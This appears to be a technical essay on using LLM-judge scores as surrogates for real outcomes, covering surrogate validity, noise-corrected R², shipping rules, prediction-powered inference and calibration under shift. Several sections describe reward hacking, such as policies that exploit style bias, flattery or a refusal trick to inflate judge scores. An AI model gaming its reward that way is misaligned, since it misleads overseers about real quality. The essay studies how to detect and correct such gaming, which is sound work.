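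Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to AI products. He writes τ_S for a change's true effect on the score and τ_Y for its true effect on the outcome. He uses two constructed cases to prove that neither Prentice's condition nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other.

For the case where only Prentice's condition holds, suppose the support company runs assistants for many clients. For each client, an extra point of score changes the outcome by a fixed amount, whichever version of the assistant wrote the reply. Knowing the version then adds nothing once the score is known, as Prentice requires. But the fixed amount differs between clients, and these four kinds of change are equally common:

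| Effect on score (τ_S) | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome (τ_Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Half of the changes that raise the score by 1 harm the outcome, and so do half of those that raise it by 2, so the size of the score gain doesn't help decide which changes to ship. This case depends on the link between score and outcome varying between clients. If a one-point gain in the score changed the outcome by the same amount for every client, a change's effect on the outcome would always be a fixed multiple of its effect on the score.

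In the opposite case, a change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, δ, but within each version the two measures vary randomly and independently from reply to reply. The score then predicts the outcome perfectly across changes, even though it can't show which replies from a single version helped. Prentice's condition fails, because knowing which version wrote a reply improves the prediction of its outcome even when the score is known. A calibration function learned on the old version would be flat, and its mean residual on the new version would be δ, so the new version would fail a large enough transport test. The company could still use the average score to decide what to ship.

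### The surrogate index works at the level of individuals

Landesberg and Narayan developed their method from the surrogate index, which also starts from individuals. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applied the index to a job-training programme in California and showed that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on mean employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller.

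*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random after accounting for background variables. Prentice's condition must hold given the short-term measurements and those variables. The link between the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome must also carry over to the experiment, much as transport requires.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unobserved common cause of the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome can break Prentice's condition, even when the treatment affects the outcome only through those measurements. For example, people with more free time use an online service more both this week and next year. An index learned from their behaviour attributes some of the effect of free time to this week's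 use, so it overestimates how much a change that raises this week's use will raise next year's.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. To avoid confounding, the experts generally preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments. But a team needs at least as many long experiments as its index has components, and many organisations have too few.

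The experts also thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Across 200 A/B tests at Netflix, which randomly gave users the old or the new version, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 per cent of the time. Reversals were more common when platforms changed how they ranked content for quality. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The surrogates in these examples were early measurements of users' behaviour, which are closer to the outcome than a model's rating of a reply, so reversals may not be as rare with model judges.

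### Noise makes a good surrogate look weak

We can only estimate τ_S and τ_Y, because an evaluation covers a limited number of tasks and an A/B test includes a limited number of customers. Schultzberg shows how much this matters with an invented example of a support assistant. The outcome is the share of problems solved without a hand-off to a human or a repeat contact within seven days. Effects are in percentage points.

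| | Effect on score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True variance between changes | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance from sampling noise | 1 | 0.09 |
| Observed variance | 5 | 0.18 |
| Reliability (true ÷ observed) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. If the sampling errors in the two measurements are unrelated, they increase the variances but don't change the covariance, whose square here is 0.216. The true R² is therefore 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6, but the observed R² is 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. Multiplying the true R² by both reliabilities also gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that looked only at the observed R² might abandon a useful evaluation.

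To correct for noise, the team squares each experiment's standard error to get its sampling variance, then subtracts the average sampling variance from each observed variance, which recovers 4 and 0.09. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected R² averaged 0.53. The corrected R² still had a typical error of 0.17, so a single log of 200 changes gives only a rough estimate of the relationship.

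Subtraction makes the estimate worse when the errors in the two measurements are correlated. Suppose the company measures the outcome in the same conversations that the judge scores. If the new version happens to get easier customers, both measurements rise. In Schultzberg's simulations, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 when the true value was 0.6.

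Sigerson and colleagues explain that analysts can see this error by randomly reshuffling users between the two groups. Every true effect is then zero, yet the estimated effects on related metrics still appear strongly linked across experiments. One remedy is to split each experiment in half and measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and on the outcome in the other.

A log can also mislead if the company only ran A/B tests on changes that had passed an informal check of the score, because the remaining variation in scores can then be smaller than the noise the company subtracts from it. In one such example, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated as 1.

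### A rule for shipping, killing or testing

Schultzberg turns the corrected figures into a decision rule by assuming that true effects and measurement errors follow normal distributions. In his example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. For a new change with a measured score gain of x, the expected effect on the outcome is

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 · (x − 0.5).

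The slope of 0.093 is the covariance, 0.465, divided by the observed variance of the score effects, 5. The true effect varies around m(x) with a variance of 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, or a standard deviation of 0.216. The chance that the change fails to help is therefore

P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | x) = Φ(−m(x)/0.216),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At a score gain of 2.94 points, the expected effect is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of failure is 10 per cent. The same calculation for harmful changes gives a lower threshold of −3.02.

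| Measured change in score | Decision | Share of changes | Average risk of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.94 or more | Ship | 14% | 4.9% |
| Between the thresholds | A/B test | 80% | – |
| −3.02 or less | Kill | 6% | 5.4% |

Even with a fairly strong relationship, the rule lets the company skip only one A/B test in five. With a true R² of 0.3, it would let the company skip about one in 33. Halving the standard error of the score effect lowers the shipping threshold to 2.36 points, but testing more past changes does not reduce the noise in the new measurement.

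The 10 per cent limit applies at the threshold. The average risk is lower because many shipped changes score well above it. A team that keeps editing its instructions until the score just reaches +2.94 loses that margin. The rule limits how often a shipped change fails to help, but not how much damage a bad one does.

In practice, the company has to estimate the means, variances and covariance from its own log of past changes. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5 per cent limit on the error rate among shipped changes. The average error rate stayed below the limit, but 20 per cent of logs with 100 past changes produced a rule whose error rate exceeded it. With 400 past changes, this fell to 6 per cent of logs.

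### A judge that treats the two versions differently

Subtracting noise doesn't remove a judge's bias, which made a worse assistant look better in the example of the fluent bad replies. It can also hide an improvement. Suppose a change raises the share of good replies from 63 to 65 per cent, a true gain of 2.0 points. The judge passes 90 per cent of good replies (its sensitivity) and rejects 95 per cent of bad ones (its specificity). If it treats both versions alike, the pass rates are

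old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%

new: 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 60.25%.

The measured gain is 1.7 points, which is the true gain times 0.85 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If the same factor applies to every change in the log, R² is unaffected.

Now suppose the new version's style leads the judge to pass only 87 per cent of the good replies. The new pass rate is 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30 per cent, and the measured effect is −0.25 points.

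Adding tasks makes the wrong answer more precise but doesn't correct it. With 1,000 separate tasks for each version, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the score falls about 55 per cent of the time. With a million, the standard error is 0.07 points and the score falls almost every time.

The company can measure how much the judge's error rates differ between versions by having people label replies from both. If it knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between versions, a measured effect of −0.25 could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2. The bias may also depend on the type of change. A judge that overrates its own model's writing would distort the measured effect of a model swap more than the effect of a small prompt edit, which would then distort the relationship the company learns from its log.

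### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg's only test on real data uses the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of 32,487 experiments in which a media site showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. He took a part of the archive set aside for exploration and removed tests with too few views and tests from a period when the randomisation had failed, which left 183 headline changes. GPT-4o mini rated each headline from 0 to 100 five times, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

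Changes in the score barely predicted changes in clicks. Noise does not explain this, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the score and 0.74 for the clicks, and the R² corrected for noise was only 0.023. To keep the risk that clicks would fall when the score rose at 10 per cent, the rule required a score gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale. No change could meet that threshold, so none shipped on the score alone and all 183 went to an A/B test.

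The judge's instructions probably explain much of this. The judge had to score how clearly each headline described what readers would get, without holding back the point to force a click, but holding back the point may be what makes people click. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and presents the analysis as a demonstration that the rule prevents shipping when the evidence is weak. The analysis doesn't show that model judges generally fail to predict outcomes, and it involves headlines rather than replies from an AI system. The 10 types of headline change had between 9 and 27 examples each, too few to show whether the score worked for any one of them.

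### Outcomes disappear once the rule is in use

Before the company adopts the rule, it has A/B results for every change in its log. Afterwards it collects them only for changes between the two thresholds. If large score gains stop leading to solved problems, the harm will come from changes that the company ships without measuring their outcomes. Data from the middle range can't rule this out, because they would look the same whether large gains still help or do harm.

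Schultzberg simulated such a break as a case of reward hacking. The outcome improved as before up to a true score gain of 2 points, but each point beyond that lowered the expected outcome by 0.08. The company kept shipping about 19 of 150 candidates in each period, and about six of those 19 (31 per cent) failed to help. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7 per cent of runs.

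The company can remedy this by A/B testing a random sample of the changes it ships on the score. Because the sample is random, its results represent all such changes, and they should show an average gain of 0.38 points if the rule still works. When the company audited 40 per cent of shipped changes in this way, it detected the break in 96 per cent of runs, typically three and a half periods after the break began. It then went back to testing every change, which cut harmful launches per run from 59 to 23. An audit needn't delay a launch, since a small group of customers can keep the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

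Refitting the rule to the audit results without testing for a break worked less well, with 31 harmful launches per run. After the break, the risk of harm was at least 21 per cent at every score gain, so no refitted rule could have kept it within the promised limit.

### Whether an optimised policy belongs with past changes

The method assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the changes in the log. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. A policy optimised against the judge may well violate it, as the quality-and-style model shows.

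Suppose the company's past changes mostly altered quality. Their effects on quality have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and their effects on style are independent of those on quality, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Across these changes, R² is 0.87, and each point of score predicts 0.91 points of outcome. If optimisation then produces the style-only policy, which raises the score by 2 and lowers the outcome by 1, this rule predicts that the outcome will rise by 1.8, with a chance of harm below one in a million.

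The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop called this problem "metric gaming". In past experiments, a platform might find that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60. If it then notifies everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 rises for a reason that has little to do with activity on day 60. The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only among experiments of the same class, and that a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

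Choosing the class is hard. If model swaps raise both score and outcome on average while prompt edits lower both, pooling them can produce an R² of 0.81 even though the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. The problem is worse when the company can't tell the groups apart. In one simulation, the link between score and outcome was weaker for a fifth of all changes, and the log didn't show which ones. The estimate of R² was nearly right, but 26 per cent of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10 per cent. A log that mixes ordinary edits with a few unlabelled attempts to raise the judge's score could have the same problem.

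A score that predicted the outcome for past interventions may not do so for a new kind. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, run when patients had few other drugs to turn to afterwards, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease progressed predicted its effect on survival with a trial-level R² of 0.98. Buyse, Saad and colleagues report that the figure was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues had already called it a "leap of faith" to assume that the old relationship would hold for a new treatment. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which Schultzberg co-wrote, reaches a similar conclusion about using language models to simulate people's responses in experiments. Historical data can show that such a surrogate fails, but can't confirm that it works for a truly novel treatment.

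The company could treat optimised policies as a separate class and learn the relationship only from earlier policies optimised against the same judge. It would need A/B results for a hundred or more of them, and would have to A/B test every optimised policy until then. The class would also change as the optimisation grew stronger. In the example where one reply in 1,000 has an undeserved top score, the company would log the launches with 16 and then 33 drafts per message as successes, but the next launch, with 100, would lower the outcome.

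## What to do when the link fails

When a policy fails the transport test, the company knows that its calibration function is wrong on average for that policy, and its sample of labels shows roughly how wrong. Suppose the old support assistant solves 70 per cent of customers' problems. A new version has answered 5,000 messages, and the calibration function predicts that it solved 74 per cent of the problems. The company phones 200 of the customers, chosen at random. The calibration function predicted 75 per cent for those 200, but only 62 per cent had their problem solved, so the mean residual is −0.13, about four standard errors from zero.

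### Four responses to a failed test

| Response | Result for the new assistant | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Report ranks only | A place above or below the old assistant | A predicted gap that outweighs any difference in mean residuals |
| Refit the calibration function | A value, and a new prediction at each score | New labels across the whole score range |
| Add the mean residual | 0.74 − 0.13 = 61 per cent | A random sample of new labels |
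| Use oracle labels alone | 62 per cent | A random sample of new labels |

Reporting only ranks would give the wrong answer here, even though it seems cautious. The new assistant is four points above the old one according to the predictions, but eight or nine points below it according to the labels. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that rankings can invert when the calibration error differs between policies, for instance because the judge overrates flattery. The company has to compare the policies' mean residuals to know whether a ranking is safe, and the labels it needs for that would also let it estimate each policy's absolute level.

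Refitting the rule corrects the predicted outcome at each score, which matters if the company uses scores to decide which replies a human should check. With 200 labels the new rule will be rough, and adding the old labels won't help because they reflect a link that no longer holds. The company also needs residuals from labels it didn't use to fit the new rule. Landesberg and Narayan split the labels into parts, and for each part they fit the rule on the other parts and compute residuals on that one.

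Adding the mean residual corrects only the average. If all the error occurs at a score of 0.9, subtracting 0.13 from every prediction makes the predictions at other scores worse. Landesberg and Narayan therefore prefer to refit, and by default they withhold a level claim even when the correction is available. That is sensible for a company that relies on individual predictions, but the correction is enough for a level claim, which concerns only the average.

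### Why a bad rule costs precision and not correctness

Let N be the number of the new policy's replies that the judge has scored, and m the number that the company has labelled at random. The residual-corrected estimate is the average prediction plus the average residual:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Sᵢ, Xᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Sⱼ, Xⱼ)],

where i runs over the scored replies and j over the labelled ones. Since both samples come from the new policy, the expected value of V̂ is

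E′[f] + E′[Y] − E′[f] = E′[Y] = V(π′).

The calibration function cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased even if the function doesn't transport. If the company replaced its rule with one that predicts 0.9 for every reply, the average residual would be 0.62 − 0.90 = −0.28. The estimate would then be 0.90 − 0.28 = 0.62, the same as the estimate from the labels alone.

The cancellation depends on three conditions. The labels must be a random sample of the new policy's own replies, or the company must correct for unequal chances of selection. The rule must not have been fitted to the labels that supply the residuals. The labels must also be right on average.

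Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have many machine predictions and few direct measurements. For an average, their method is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. It gives a 95 per cent interval of

V̂ ± 1.96 √(σ_ε²/m + σ_f²/N),

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the residuals and σ_f that of the predictions. The formula treats the labelled and unlabelled replies as separate samples, which makes almost no difference here. With σ_ε = 0.45 and σ_f = 0.15, the company's interval is 61 per cent plus or minus 6.3 points. The labels alone give 62 per cent plus or minus 6.7 points.

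The judge has therefore contributed little. It could even have done harm, because predictions unrelated to the outcome add their own noise to the residuals. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

V̂(λ) = average label + λ · (average prediction for unlabelled replies − average prediction for labelled replies).

The term in brackets corrects for chance in which customers were sampled. The rule rated the 200 customers' replies slightly above average, so the estimate moves down a little. With λ = 0 the company uses only its labels, and with λ = 1 it applies the full residual correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size when λ is fixed in advance. In practice, analysts estimate the best λ from the data, so in small samples the estimate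 is only approximately unbiased.

When λ is set to its best value and there are many more unlabelled than labelled replies, the share of labels saved is the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. In the public benchmark sample that Sood analysed, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the labels, which would save about 15 per cent of them. A correlation of 0.9 would save 81 per cent. A company with a weak judge therefore loses little by ignoring it and reporting a result based on the labels alone.

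A similar rule applies when estimating the difference between two systems that have answered the same prompts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the fraction of labels saved is then the squared correlation between the differences in score and the differences in human rating. Even a metric that tends to score the worse output higher can save labels, because the correction works with negative correlations as well as positive ones. But differences between replies to the same prompt are harder to predict. A judge whose scores correlate with the labels at 0.27 among such replies, as in Landesberg's best-of-n data, would save only about 7 per cent of the labels.

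The correction works best when the company applies it to every policy, whether or not the policy passes the transport test. Suppose the true bias is −0.05 and the standard error is 0.02, so that the policy fails the test half the time. If the company corrects only after a failure, the estimated residual it uses averages about −0.066, so the correction is too large. If the policy passes, the company makes no correction and publishes a figure that is 0.05 too high. Always adding the estimated residual removes the bias on average. The test still helps the company decide whether it can stop labelling each new policy, but the level claim no longer depends on the test.

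### Correcting the judge's error rates

A company that wants to avoid labelling replies from every policy has to assume that something stays the same between policies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that the judge's error rates do, and use the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate the share of good replies from the judge's pass rate. They show that the residual correction is biased if the labelled replies come from a source with a different share of good replies, while their method is not. This is a fair objection to reusing labels from an old policy, but it doesn't apply when the company labels a random sample of the new policy's replies.

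The assumption fails when a new policy writes more persuasive bad replies, as the more fluent assistant did. The judge passed 77 per cent of its replies, but only 60 per cent were good. With the old assistant's rates (90 per cent of good replies passed, 80 per cent of bad ones rejected), the formula gives

(0.77 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 81 per cent.

The correction has made the estimate worse than the raw pass rate. With the new rates of 95 and 50 per cent, the correction gives (0.77 + 0.50 − 1)/0.45 = 60 per cent, but measuring those rates requires labels from the new policy. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes and large samples, the residual correction gives a more precise estimate from such labels. Schultzberg points out that the problem also arises when a judge scores live conversations during an A/B test, because it comes from the judge's behaviour and not from where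 the scoring happens.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses Mistral Large to judge real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38).

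| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Error-rate correction, rates shared by both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Sharing the error rates gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. The formula divides by J, so when J is low, a small mismatch between the models' error rates becomes a large error in the estimate. PPI++ gives a useless judge almost no weight. It was the only method that got the direction right, although its interval still missed the true value. An unrepresentative set of labels could explain the miss, because random labelling removes bias only on average over repeated samples. Fiedler advises caution with every estimate when the judge is this poor.

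He recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates, but passing that check is not enough. On mathematics questions with the same judge, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 0.089 behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was actually 0.003 ahead.

Even when a judge's error rates are stable, correcting its scores for them may give a less precise estimate than using the labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right at least 85 per cent of the time for the correction to beat the labels alone, however many replies it scores. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena data met the formula's condition, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

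*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the method by building the judge's error rates into the estimation and letting them differ between regions of the output space. This would help if a new policy wrote more replies of a kind on which the judge is known to be lenient, but not if the judge became more lenient within each kind.

### Calibration for shifted inputs

Other methods reuse old labels but give more weight to those from examples that resemble the new data. In the earlier example on response length, short replies with a score of 0.8 solved 75 per cent of problems and long ones 55 per cent. If the new assistant writes only long replies, the company can discard the labels for short ones and correctly predict 55 per cent. But suppose the new assistant's replies are long because they are padded, and solve only 45 per cent. The company would still predict 55 per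 cent, because the old data contains no padded replies like these.

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies reweighting to conformal inference. Conformal inference puts an interval around each predicted rating and uses labelled examples to set its width, so that a chosen share of the intervals, say 90 per cent, contain the true rating. This guarantee requires the labelled and new examples to be interchangeable. When the new examples come from a different distribution, reweighting the labelled ones can restore the guarantee, but whole texts differ in so many ways that estimates of the weights become unreliable. The paper's method, RoWCI, therefore summarises each input by a few features that explain the judge's errors, and weights the labelled examples to match the new ones on those features.

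In the paper's experiments, which included changes of model, response policy and topic, the share of intervals containing the true rating was closer to the target than with other methods. This is encouraging for ordinary changes of policy, but the guarantee applies only to the features in the summary. If optimisation raises the judge's score in a new way that the summary leaves out, old and new replies can match on every feature and still have different outcomes.

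*SCOPE* (2026) shows how large the risk is without such an adjustment. Its method lets a judge abstain when it is unsure and aims to keep errors among the remaining verdicts to 10 per cent. Thresholds learned on one benchmark worked on another of similar difficulty. When the threshold came from an easier benchmark, the error rate reached 20 per cent. When it came from a harder one, errors stayed between 3.5 and 6.7 per cent, but the judge abstained more often than necessary. The paper recommends recalibrating on the target data whenever possible.

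A correct interval is no substitute for a level claim. *CS-WCP* (2026) cautions that reaching the target coverage does not show that a judge is accurate or unbiased. For example, 90% of the intervals could contain the true rating while most true ratings lie in the lower half of their intervals, and the average prediction would then be too high.

### Comparing pairs when the scale drifts

Sometimes all the judge's scores shift by the same amount. If an update raises every score by 0.1, the old calibration function overrates all policies, but the gap between two replies to the same prompt is unchanged. Sood proposes estimating how often one policy beats another instead of estimating each policy's value. The judge scores both policies' replies to each prompt, and the company labels which reply is truly better for a small share of the pairs, counting a tie as half a win. It then learns a function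 m(d) that converts a score gap d into a probability of winning. The average of m(d) over all prompts is the estimated win rate.

When the judge gave different scores to two labelled base-policy responses in the public benchmark sample, it picked the better one 73.6 per cent of the time. Sood also compared the base policy with three other policies on the same prompts, and the judge was right in 22 of the 26 comparisons without a tie. It was right in all 18 untied comparisons with the deliberately unhelpful policy. For the other two policies, it gave equal scores in 21 of 29 comparisons and was right in four of the remaining eight. The method suits a judge that can separate clearly different policies, but this sample offers little evidence that the judge can rank similar ones.

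Pairing removes only drift that affects both policies equally. If the new assistant's reassuring tone adds 0.1 to its scores, every gap shifts by 0.1 and m is wrong for that pair, so Sood's estimator needs its own form of transport. Labels on a random sample from that pair can supply a residual correction, as they do for a single policy's level.

A win rate also leaves out the size of each win. An assistant could improve 60 per cent of replies by 0.1 and worsen the rest by 0.5, winning most comparisons but lowering the average outcome by 0.14. A win rate doesn't show whether either assistant reaches a required standard either, such as solving 70 per cent of problems.

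### Repairing the score used in training

The residual correction fixes an estimate but doesn't change the incentive in training, because adding −0.13 to every reply's reward doesn't change the ranking of replies.

Refitting may not help either. In the quality-and-style model, the style-only policy had a mean score of 2 and a true outcome of −1. If the company labels that policy's replies and refits, it gets f(S) = 0.25S − 1.5. This rule predicts the policy's mean outcome correctly, but it still rises with the score, so further training against it still rewards more style. If the company instead pools equal numbers of old and new labels, the slope is zero and every reply gets the same reward. No function of the score can separate quality from style, because the score combines them into one number. To fix the incentive, the company has to retrain a reward model that takes the replies as input,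 or add a measure of style.

Fresh labels on the current policy's output are especially useful for such retraining because optimisation makes replies with undeserved high scores more common. In the example where one reply in 1,000 had an undeserved top score, the company needed to label about 3,000 replies from the base policy to be fairly sure of seeing one. Once it selects the top-scoring reply from 1,000 drafts, 63 per cent of the selected replies have the flaw, and a sample of five includes at least one flawed reply 99 per cent of the time. Because the labels record the true outcome, the company can also set aside a random share of them to measure whether retraining has helped.

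The company can look for flaws before training exposes them, by searching for replies that the reward model overrates, labelling them and adding them to the reward model's training data. Zhao and colleagues did this with empty answers, which their retrained judges then almost always rejected. Since an answer with no content can't be correct, this was a real improvement and not just agreement with another judge. But the result covers the judges' verdicts on a known flaw, not the outcomes of a policy trained against them. Liu and colleagues tried an easier repair, rewriting their gold judge's instructions, with less success.

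Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble, hoping that the models make different mistakes. Suppose a policy increases the style of its replies by 2 units, and three models reward each unit by 1, 1 and 0. The average reward rises by about 1.3, but the lowest doesn't rise, so training on the lowest score would remove the incentive to add style. If the third model rewarded each unit by 0.5 instead, the lowest score would rise by 1 and the policy could still exploit the ensemble.

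An ensemble protects against a mistake only if at least one member doesn't make it. Models trained on similar data may well share weaknesses. The refusal trick that misled Liu and colleagues' gold judge also worked on GPT-4.1 in creative writing, so an ensemble of those two models would have offered little protection against it on creative-writing prompts.

Disagreement and uncertainty can still help decide what humans should label. *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes that updating a policy during training can move its replies away from the calibration data, which undermines conformal guarantees. It gives each new reply an interval of plausible rewards instead of a single number, using RoWCI to allow for the shift, and trains on how the intervals compare. It also describes CONST, which chooses prompts for human labelling by the size of their conformal prediction sets. Both approaches make most sense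 where the judge's uncertainty is visible. A reply that the judge scores completely wrongly may get a high score and a narrow interval, so part of each batch for labelling should still be chosen at random.

### How often to relabel

Training against a repaired score starts the same process again, because the repaired score is still a surrogate. The policy no longer gains from the old flaw and moves towards replies that the repaired score still overrates. A penalty on distance from the base policy, such as the chi-squared penalty, slows this movement but doesn't provide measurements of the new replies' true outcomes.

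Audits should be timed by how far the policy has moved rather than by a fixed calendar. In the quality-and-style model, if a policy adds only style, the predicted outcome becomes too high by 0.75 points for each point the score rises. A company that can tolerate an error of 0.15 therefore has to audit each time the mean score rises by 0.2, or ten times over a rise of 2. Each audit would need about 390 labels to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an error of that size at the 5 per cent significance level, so ten audits would need roughly 3,900.

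In practice the company doesn't know how fast errors build up, and the score can stay level while the policy's replies change. Relabelling therefore makes sense after any change to the judge, the reward model, the training data or the assistant's instructions, and after a marked rise in the score. An early audit is weak evidence about later training. Liu and colleagues' policy probably learned its refusal trick only after 700 steps or more, so labels from step 500 might have shown nothing wrong.

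The company also needs to keep some labels out of the retraining in each round. The winner's curse applies to the choice of checkpoint too, so the launched policy needs a random sample of labels drawn after the last update and the final choice of checkpoint.
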